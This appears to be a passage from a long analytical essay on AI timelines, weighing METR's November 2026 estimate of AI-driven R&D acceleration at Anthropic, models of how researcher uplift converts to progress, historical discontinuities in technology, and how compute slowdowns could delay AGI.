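Three months later, new evidence moved all three of them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

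METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3x or 3x. In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

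Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give results from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from all developers gives 1.4x. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes differences between the newest models harder to measure.

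The accelerated pathway depends more on what is causing the acceleration than on how fast it is. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but that other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. The spread of reasoning models may have been one of those factors. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

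METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This answers a worry raised in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview had benefited from an unusually large training run that Anthropic could not keep repeating. But METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described only "signs of life". AI therefore seems to be speeding up people who still make the main decisions, which fits the first two links of the chain better than the third.

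### How much of the evidence is public

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see the capability trend but not METR's reasons for crediting AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

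METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of the company's models. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. None of this suggests bad faith, but readers have to take the 80% judgement on trust.

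In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below twofold. But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and added that the speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

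### The November 2026 forecast

The AI Futures Project published a new forecast five days after METR's report. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI alone is speeding up progress by about 1.7x (one way to calculate this is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the simulation had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. That speedup is also five months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*.

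All the forecasters now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a major deliberate slowdown, and they give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. They also ran several simple extrapolations.

| Method | When the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
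| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulation runs that reach 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks, because they draw on overlapping evidence from or about one company. The February date also relies on keeping only the runs that match an observation that had less than a 4% chance in the simulation. The observation may be wrong, or the simulation may be wrong in a way that also affects its later predictions, and keeping only the matching runs doesn't address either possibility. The forecasters accept that the simulation went wrong somewhere but could not settle on why. When they also required the runs to match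 a 1.2x effect in May 2026, the dates moved later.

The 1.7x is also uncertain because it depends on the overall speed-up. If the 80% is right, AI's contribution is about 1.2x when the overall speed-up is 1.3x, and about 2.4x when it is 3x. The 1.4x estimate for all developers gives a contribution of about 1.3x, which would have been far less surprising in August.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who also takes short timelines very seriously, thinks the forecast goes a little too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He also says that many of the people who suddenly updated should have done so months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting.

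### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why AI would have to speed up researchers much more than twofold to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

1. Capabilities depend on both software and training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
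2. Software progress depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up labour by some factor speeds up software progress only by its square root. Labour then has to be 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still. Cotra's rough guess for the uplift needed today is 10x.

This means each researcher gets ten days of work done every day. That is much more than having a team of ten, since ten people rarely do ten times the work of one.

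The growth rates given earlier for the central pathway, roughly fourfold a year for training compute and threefold for algorithms, allow a check on the first step. Software then contributes about 44% of progress on a logarithmic scale:

overall speed-up = 0.56 + 0.44 × software speed-up

Doubling the total requires software progress to be about 3.3 times as fast, slightly above Cotra's range. The 1.7x speedup inferred to come from AI requires software progress to be about 2.6 times as fast.

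Informal polls at Anthropic seem to fit the accelerated pathway. Staff used emoji reactions on Slack to report how much the latest model sped up their own work, and by October 2026 the reported speedup had reached 12x. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence.

An earlier estimate from Anthropic's code output was much lower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, started from the eightfold increase in merged code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives

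researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The 2.8 figure barely changes under different assumptions about how well code can substitute for thinking and other work. If other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers would have had no reason to produce more than twice as much code, but they produced eight times as much.

The main weakness is that lines of code may have become less valuable. AI can take more lines to do the same thing, and people now write tools they would not have bothered with before. The estimate falls to about 2x after adjusting for the verbosity METR measured in an early-2025 trial. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5x, though the figure could be higher if AI also helps with other tasks.

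To turn this into a pace of research, Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

With experiment compute held fixed, a 2.5x speedup in research labour makes software progress about 1.7x faster and, by the formula above, overall AI progress only about 1.3x faster. The coding gains of spring 2026 therefore helped individual researchers a lot but sped up AI progress as a whole only modestly.

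The conversion from productivity uplift to overall progress is disputed. When its staff were reporting a 4x uplift, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt doubts this and expects an uplift of about 40x to do much more than double progress. If Anthropic's conversion were right, even the 12x uplift from the Slack polls could not explain METR's result.

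### Trials and surveys

Randomised trials are the best way to avoid inflated self-reports, but they have become hard to run. In METR's first trial, with early-2025 models, experienced open-source developers were about 20% slower with AI but believed they were about 20% faster. The follow-up found uplifts of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR (2026) thinks the true figure was probably higher, because some developers declined to take part, or kept some tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed them up. Developers also now run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures their output well.

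The follow-up figures are best read as a lower bound for the developers and models METR tested. They don't refute a 2x uplift at Anthropic in August 2026, since its staff were more practised and the models newer. But the first trial is a good reason not to take the staff's own estimates at face value. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

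It would be better to ask survey respondents what they would give up to keep their AI models. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that, under Greenblatt's formula and some further assumptions, an uplift of 7x implies that Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its computing power for experiments, or 98% of its researchers, to losing its AI models. Tadepalli suspects that few of the company's researchers would agree.

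OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to an uplift of about 1.3x. But GPT-5.2 was already a capable model in late 2025, so the 1.3x includes only what newer models have added since then. The total uplift from AI must be larger, though it is probably far below 12x.

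This question would make a good indicator for the accelerated pathway. By Greenblatt's formula, AI has doubled the pace of software research when researchers would rather lose about 79% of their experiment compute than all use of AI. Researchers can more easily think honestly about that trade than about how many times more productive AI makes them.

### Scarce computing power for experiments

However fast AI makes researchers, they could still have to wait for experimental results. Testing a new training method usually means training models with it, which takes chips and time. If progress is limited by how many experiments can be run, making researchers faster mostly adds to the backlog of experiments.

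How strict this limit is depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Greenblatt's formula assumes that it can do so fairly well, so progress keeps rising as labour increases. A version with the same weights but an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which makes the two inputs harder to swap, behaves very differently:

software speed-up = 1 / (0.55/labour speed-up + 0.45)

| Labour speed-up, with experiment compute fixed | Software speed-up, Greenblatt's formula | Software speed-up, harder substitution |
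|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.5x | 1.4x |
| 10x | 3.5x | 2.0x |
| 100x | 12.6x | 2.2x |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.2x |

The two formulas give nearly the same result at 2x but very different results at 100x, so evidence from the early stages of automation does little to show which is right. *AI 2027* falls between the extremes. Agent-4's enormous workforce speeds up progress only about fiftyfold because OpenBrain runs short of compute for experiments.

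Better researchers can reduce the need for experiments by testing ideas on smaller models, wasting fewer runs on bugs and picking ideas that are more likely to work. This is why research taste matters so much in the AI Futures Model. Kwa estimates that the supply of chips is also growing about threefold a year, which by itself would raise research input 1.6-fold a year under Greenblatt's formula. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding may be the strongest reply, but it rests on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

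METR's estimate would be evidence against the stricter formula if the 80% is right and Anthropic's computing power for experiments has grown no faster than before. The inferred 1.7x speedup from AI requires software progress to be about 2.6 times as fast, but the stricter formula allows at most 2.2 times from labour alone.

Tadepalli thinks experiment compute has probably grown faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would speed up by about 1.24x without any contribution from AI. Tadepalli therefore expects this faster growth to explain roughly as much of the acceleration as AI does.

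The objection seems strong. It matters for the forecast because a company can shift chips from other uses to experiments only until those uses run short of them, while gains from AI could keep growing. A public figure for Anthropic's experiment compute in 2025 and 2026 would help settle the question more than another staff poll.

### From AI research to AGI

A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would not yet be AGI. It might be superb at improving scores that a computer can check and still be poor at law, management or teaching. In the AI Futures Model, the step from there to TED-AI consists mostly of more AI research. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines dispute this step, because they expect progress in other fields to depend on collecting data from those fields. METR's report covers only AI research, so it should not change the mind of anyone who doubts this step.

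Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind's progress. Six months earlier, its public models were well behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. By November it had largely closed the gap, although its published results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to the acceleration METR describes at Anthropic. If AI uplift were already decisive, the company with the most uplift should have pulled away. This is only modest evidence, because catching up is easier than leading and the best internal models may still be far apart.

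Most experts have not expected a research loop this decade. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel for the fourth time, asking about AI research and the companies that do it. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

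The test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the score is noisy. But the institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

The panel's business forecasts were similarly restrained. The median expert expected the value of top AI companies per employee to rise only about 40% by the end of 2030. The median forecast for when there would be three companies worth $10 billion each with at most five employees apiece was 2032. These forecasts suggest that the panel did not expect AI to replace most researchers soon. The panel's record on coding is a good reason to discount its doubts about the first link, but it has little bearing on research taste, experiment compute or the step from AI research to other work.

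## The discontinuous pathway and how to recognise a jump

On the discontinuous pathway, AI capability jumps far above its earlier trend, whenever that happens. Commentators call almost every major release a leap, so checking this pathway requires a way to measure jumps. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the past trend would suggest, and measures its size by how many years early the progress arrived.

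Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In general:

size of jump = (new record − old record) / earlier yearly rate − years since the old record

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represents. It calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a bigger one large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls outside any plausible continuation of it. The measure doesn't work for a metric that starts at zero, because any progress from zero counts as infinitely many years.

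### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts examined 38 historical trends. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and twelve had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first intercontinental missile. Nuclear weapons caused one of the biggest. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump of roughly 7,000 years.

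The researchers picked these trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so the frequencies can't show how common jumps are in general and are best read as a loose upper bound. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any one year, or roughly 2.4% over the 24 years to 2050. But such jumps supplied about 14% of all the progress in the average trend. AGI is a level of capability, so the 14% is the more relevant figure for the chance that AI reaches it in a jump.

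Single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps of at least ten years per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures. This suggests that AI is more likely to jump in one skill than in general ability. Fifteen trends also had a sharp, lasting change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

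The study included two AI trends, and neither jumped ahead of its earlier trend by as much as ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that changed how researchers approached image recognition, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a large jump convincing, though it treated the question as open. It started from an "extremely low base rate for all technologies", but it wrote this before finishing the historical study, which led Grace to conclude that jumps were more common than she had thought. The replies to the individual arguments still stand, but the starting probability should probably be somewhat higher.

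### Jumps and fast growth

A feedback loop in AI research could produce very rapid progress without a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes a year of progress every week, but this comes from an automated workforce that OpenBrain built up in stages.

Whether such growth counts as a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. Suppose AI starts to gain as much in a month as it used to gain in a year, and a company releases a new model every month. Measured from the model before it, each release is eleven months early by the old trend but on time by the new one.

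Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by measuring progress against inputs such as computing power and research effort. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities won't make large jumps as long as those inputs grow fairly gradually. They place no limit on progress per calendar year, and they consider a runaway feedback loop plausible. A year's progress in a week is compatible with their assumption if a year's worth of research was done in that week.

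The discontinuous pathway includes both a sudden breakthrough and a fast enough loop, since both would leave outsiders equally little time to react. They call for different evidence because a loop should produce smaller speed-ups first, like the one METR measured at Anthropic, while a breakthrough might give no such warning.

### What could cause a jump

**A far more efficient algorithm.** If intelligence rests on one fairly simple idea, researchers might find it all at once and make a large gain. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare, so the argument needs a reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions.

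The speed of AI progress also limits how big such a jump can look. If effective computation grows roughly twelvefold a year, as it did through early 2025, an algorithm that needs a thousandth of the computing power equals about 2.8 years of progress (log 1,000 / log 12). A ten-year jump would require an improvement of about 62 billion-fold. This calculation assumes that the new algorithm does the same things as the old ones with less computing power, so it doesn't apply to an algorithm that can do things the old ones can't do with any amount of computing power.

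**Unused computing power.** Companies have built huge data centres for today's models. A much more efficient algorithm could use all of that hardware immediately, so developers might scale up its first version a thousandfold within weeks. AI Impacts doubts that spare hardware could cause a jump by itself, because if using more of it brought outsized gains, somebody would already be doing so. The opportunity would have to appear suddenly, for example because of a new algorithm. Unused computing power would therefore make a breakthrough bigger, but it shouldn't count as a separate route to a jump.

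A skill may be nearly useless until it reaches a threshold and then be useful everywhere. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners but couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Their speed kept improving while their range was still too short, so the first plane to cross non-stop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner.

The economic reply is that people pay to cross valuable thresholds early. AI Impacts gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would build it as soon as they could, even at nearly a hundred times the cost, so bullet speed would jump without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern because they were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same effect. The reply is weaker when nobody knows where the threshold is.

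### The dispute over AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long used human evolution as evidence that AI ability could jump. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees' and broadly similar in design, yet humans went to the Moon. He concludes that a small improvement in the right place can bring an enormous gain in ability. Paul Christiano and AI Impacts give the usual reply, that evolution wasn't selecting for skill in engineering or science. AI companies are trying to make useful systems at every stage, so they should find the intermediate ones that evolution skipped. Much of the human advantage may also come from language and shared knowledge, which individual brain size doesn't measure.

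In the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argues more broadly that before anyone builds AI that can transform the world, somebody will build slightly worse AI that already has large effects. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, disputes this in the 2025 essay series *Foom & Doom*. He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered, and that language models work differently. He guesses that getting from the first version that does anything impressive to superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of work and surprisingly little computing power. The "slightly worse" systems would exist too briefly to change much.

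Byrnes's view faces the difficulty that a promising alternative should attract attention while it is still weak, because so much money now goes into AI. He could answer that methods that improve faster usually start out worse, so few people work on them until they overtake the leading approach, and many easy gains remain when everyone switches. AlexNet is mild evidence against him, because it used a previously neglected method that overtook the others but was only a few years ahead of trend.

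Shah and colleagues justify their assumption by observing that AI progress hasn't looked very discontinuous so far. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index support this observation. In Epoch AI's data from GPT-4 in March 2023 to August 2026, the biggest step from one record to the next came in September 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared. The record rose from 130.0 to 136.6 in twelve weeks. Epoch AI fitted a slope of 6 points a year to models without reasoning training, and the new record came about ten months earlier than that rate would predict. But the slope includes models released afterwards. Until then, the record had been rising by only about 3 points a year, which would make the step about two years early.

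Even two years is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The faster trend also began with this step, which fits the historical link between jumps and changes in the rate of progress.

This evidence is good for the methods it covers. Shah and colleagues limit their plan to foundation models (large, general-purpose models) that learn by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network to reduce its errors. Smooth progress in such models is weak evidence about an algorithm that nobody has found yet. Someone who thinks present methods will lead to AGI therefore has good reason to expect no big jump, but anyone who thinks AGI requires a new idea should take Byrnes more seriously.

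### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos Preview

Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 on the Epoch index in November 2026 was 5 points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra's 169. On these figures, this was the largest step since OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. At the trend of 14 points a year, 5 points are about 4.3 months of progress. Astra had come out roughly two months earlier, and over those two months the trend alone would have delivered about 2.3 points:

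size of jump = 5/14 of a year − 2 months ≈ 2.3 months

The five-month lead given earlier compares the same score with Epoch's trend line instead. Both figures are right, because Astra was already about three months ahead of the line. The smaller figure measures the jump Fable 5.2 made. It also changes less when Epoch refits its scores, provided the refit raises both models' scores by about the same amount.

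Fable 5.2's two-month lead over the schedule may be within measurement error. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for comparable models extend about three points in each direction. If the errors in the two scores are independent and of that size, the true gap could be anywhere from about half a point to nine and a half points, which would put Fable 5.2 between two months behind schedule and six months ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it a week later, so this did not resemble the scenario in which one project outpaces the world.

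AI Impacts' thresholds are too coarse for AI. A ten-year jump in November would have required a score above 310, but the whole rise from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2 is 48 points. Measuring jumps in years is still useful because it shows roughly how far a forecast should move. If the trend's slope stays the same, a two-month jump brings AGI two months closer. Bringing AGI forward from 2036 to 2029 would take a seven-year jump or a much steeper trend afterwards.

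Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a stronger candidate for a jump, though in a narrower skill. In April 2026 the company gave it only to selected organisations, citing its ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a separate index and put the model about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, was about three months ahead. Both leads are relative to a trend line, so they should be compared with Fable 5.2's five months.

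The seven months apply mainly to exploiting known flaws. It is much less clear that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

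Part of the jump the public saw also came from the timing of releases. An early internal version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in these skills, but the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. People inside the company had therefore seen an intermediate step that outsiders mostly hadn't.

### How the metric creates or hides a jump

The size of the jump made by the first transatlantic telegraph cable depended on the length of the message. For a message of 140 characters, the cable was over 2,000 years ahead of the trend, but it was so slow that a ship could deliver a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner.

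How far an AI model appears to jump ahead also depends on the metric and the assumed trend. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the success rate was 2.5% at the index's launch in October 2025, and that by July 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 had scored 16.1%. Anthropic released those two models twelve days apart. Fable 5's score came about nine months early if success had been rising by a steady number of percentage points a month, but only about three and a half months early if it had been doubling at a steady rate. On the Epoch index, Fable 5's score came about a month late by the same method.

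| Model | Metric | How early it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, September 2024 | Epoch index | 10 months at the fitted rate, 2 years at the rate visible then |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Epoch's security index | 7 months, against the trend line |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Remote Labor Index | 3.5 to 9 months, depending on the assumed trend |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Epoch index | About 1 month late |
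| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Epoch index | 2 months, or 5 against the trend line |

The size of a jump also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on the benchmark's hardest tier, where Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% a few months earlier. Anthropic's score therefore rose by more than 78 points, but the best score in the field rose by only 13, because GPT-5.5 had already reached about 75%.

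Because errors compound, smooth improvement on each step can produce a jump in results on tests with many steps. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 98% raises the chance of completing a 30-step attack from 21% to 55%. This may explain why the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found "continued improvement" on self-contained hacking challenges and "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full attack on one of the institute's simulated networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, the commentator Philip Fox calls this kind of change a dangerous threshold effect, which seems a better description than a sudden gain in underlying skill. The distinction makes little difference to a defender, since an attack that now works is equally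 harmful either way.

Other metrics hide jumps. Several of the tests that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, so the two models looked about equal. The gap became clear on newer benchmarks such as ExploitBench. But in September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, so no later model can show a jump on ExploitBench.

A broad average can also hide a gain. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* says Astra made significant gains on one firm's index of coding agents but performed much like its predecessor on that firm's general index. A strict pass mark, such as Epoch's employee standard, shows no progress until a model meets it. If several models meet it in the same month, the result will look like a jump even if the models improved steadily.

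### Signs before and after

Some jumps are predictable. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, but the fastest aircraft to have made the crossing by 1945 had averaged under 300 knots. Rockets were improving faster than planes, so, as Grace points out, anyone watching both trends could have forecast a jump in how fast weapons could be delivered.

The equivalent for AI is to track methods that are still behind but improving quickly, and to record success on each step of a long task as well as on the whole. For a new algorithm, the most useful early sign would be how fast it improves with computing power in small experiments. Mythos Preview had early signs. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 was already a notable jump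 in February 2026.

The size of a jump only becomes clear afterwards. Epoch AI published its seven-month estimate two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the estimate relied on benchmarks that didn't exist when people first compared the models. Learning whether the pace has changed takes even longer, because one release isn't enough to tell a one-off gain from the start of a steeper trend. That requires several later models. A steeper trend would bring AGI much closer than a one-off gain would.

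A reader could decide in advance to count a jump when a new model is at least a year ahead of the previous record on the Epoch index, after subtracting normal progress, and is also clearly ahead in both mathematics and software engineering. In November 2026 that would have required a score of about 185. The threshold is only illustrative, but it would exclude a narrow leap like Mythos Preview's and a modest one like Fable 5.2's. If a model passes it, the reader could then check how much more computing power and research effort went into it. A large increase would point to a research loop or a surge in spending, while a small one would be the first good evidence of the kind of breakthrough Byrnes expects.

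## The extended pathway and what could slow progress

On the extended pathway, today's methods lead to AGI without any essential new idea, but not until the 2040s. Progress falls behind its recent trend because chips or electricity run short, investors stop paying for them, or governments and companies deliberately slow development. People often add a fourth cause, that organisations are slow to adopt new technology, but this mainly delays AI's effects on the world and may not delay AGI at all.

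AGI would be delayed into the 2040s only if progress slows sharply or AGI is still a long way off. If AGI needs another 48 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the distance between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2, the index would have to rise by less than 4 points a year to delay AGI until 2040. That is about a quarter of its present rate of 14. If AGI needs 96 more points, halving the present rate is enough to move the date from late 2033 to mid-2040. Nobody knows whether 48 or 96 points is closer to the actual distance.

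### How slower growth in inputs delays AGI

AI has improved at a fairly steady pace because its inputs have multiplied every year. Going from 1,000 chips to 10,000 brings roughly the same improvement as going from 100,000 to a million, but the second step takes a hundred times as many extra chips. The same goes for the electricity to run them and, less strictly, for research staff. If a company used to quadruple its chips every year and can now only double them, an improvement that used to take one year will take two.

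A worked case comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their argument has three steps:

1. The length of task an AI can complete depends on effective compute, and so on both training computation and algorithms.
2. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power. Good ideas get harder to find, so algorithms improve at a steady rate only while computing power for experiments keeps growing exponentially.
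3. If the growth rate of computing power halves, the growth rate of effective compute therefore halves as well, and so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

A horizon that doubled every seven months would then double every fourteen. Whitfill and his co-authors applied this rule to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, AI reaches 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows.

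The same arithmetic applies to AGI. In the table, the growth rate of computing power falls in 2029 and stays lower. All dates refer to the start of the year.

| AGI arrives if the trend continues | If growth halves (4x a year becomes 2x) | If growth falls to a quarter (4x becomes 1.4x) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2031 | 2033 |
| 2032 | 2035 | 2041 |
| 2035 | 2041 | 2053 |
| 2038 | 2047 | 2065 |

A slowdown in 2029 would therefore have little effect on a forecast of AGI in 2030 but a large effect on a forecast of 2035. Someone who expects AGI within three years can mostly ignore this risk, but anyone who expects it in the mid-2030s because of present trends has to ask whether those trends will last that long.

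The evidence for the proportional rule is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the rule on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in size. Time horizon rose with training computation at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The researchers don't consider this test decisive. Their forecast dates also now look too late. AI needs only two more doublings to reach one-month tasks, which would take about seven months at the pace METR measured in November. Horizons now grow faster than they did before 2024, so the ratio between computing power and progress is evidently not fixed.

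The second step is the most contestable. It assumes that computing power is the only input to better algorithms, which rules out the accelerated pathway's feedback loop. Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version in which researchers' labour matters. In that version, algorithmic progress slows in full proportion to growth in computing power only if labour growth slows too. If AI supplies much of the labour, better algorithms could make up for scarce chips. Algorithms have recently improved threefold each year, and gains of that size could offset much of a shortage. But if the second step is right, a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress as well.

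### Chips and electricity in late 2026

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The exponential growth rate since 2024 is therefore about half the 2023 rate. There are some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, shows up in its sales.

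So growth has already halved once, and AI progress got faster over the same period, partly because the leading companies took a larger share of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. The leading companies' share can't keep rising indefinitely. If a company with a tenth of the world's AI computing power grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.6-fold, it will own all of it in a little over five years. Two such companies would together own all of it in under four.

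Companies also get more out of each chip. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. This mostly helps companies serve customers, but reinforcement learning also requires running a model on huge numbers of problems, so some of the gain should carry over to training.

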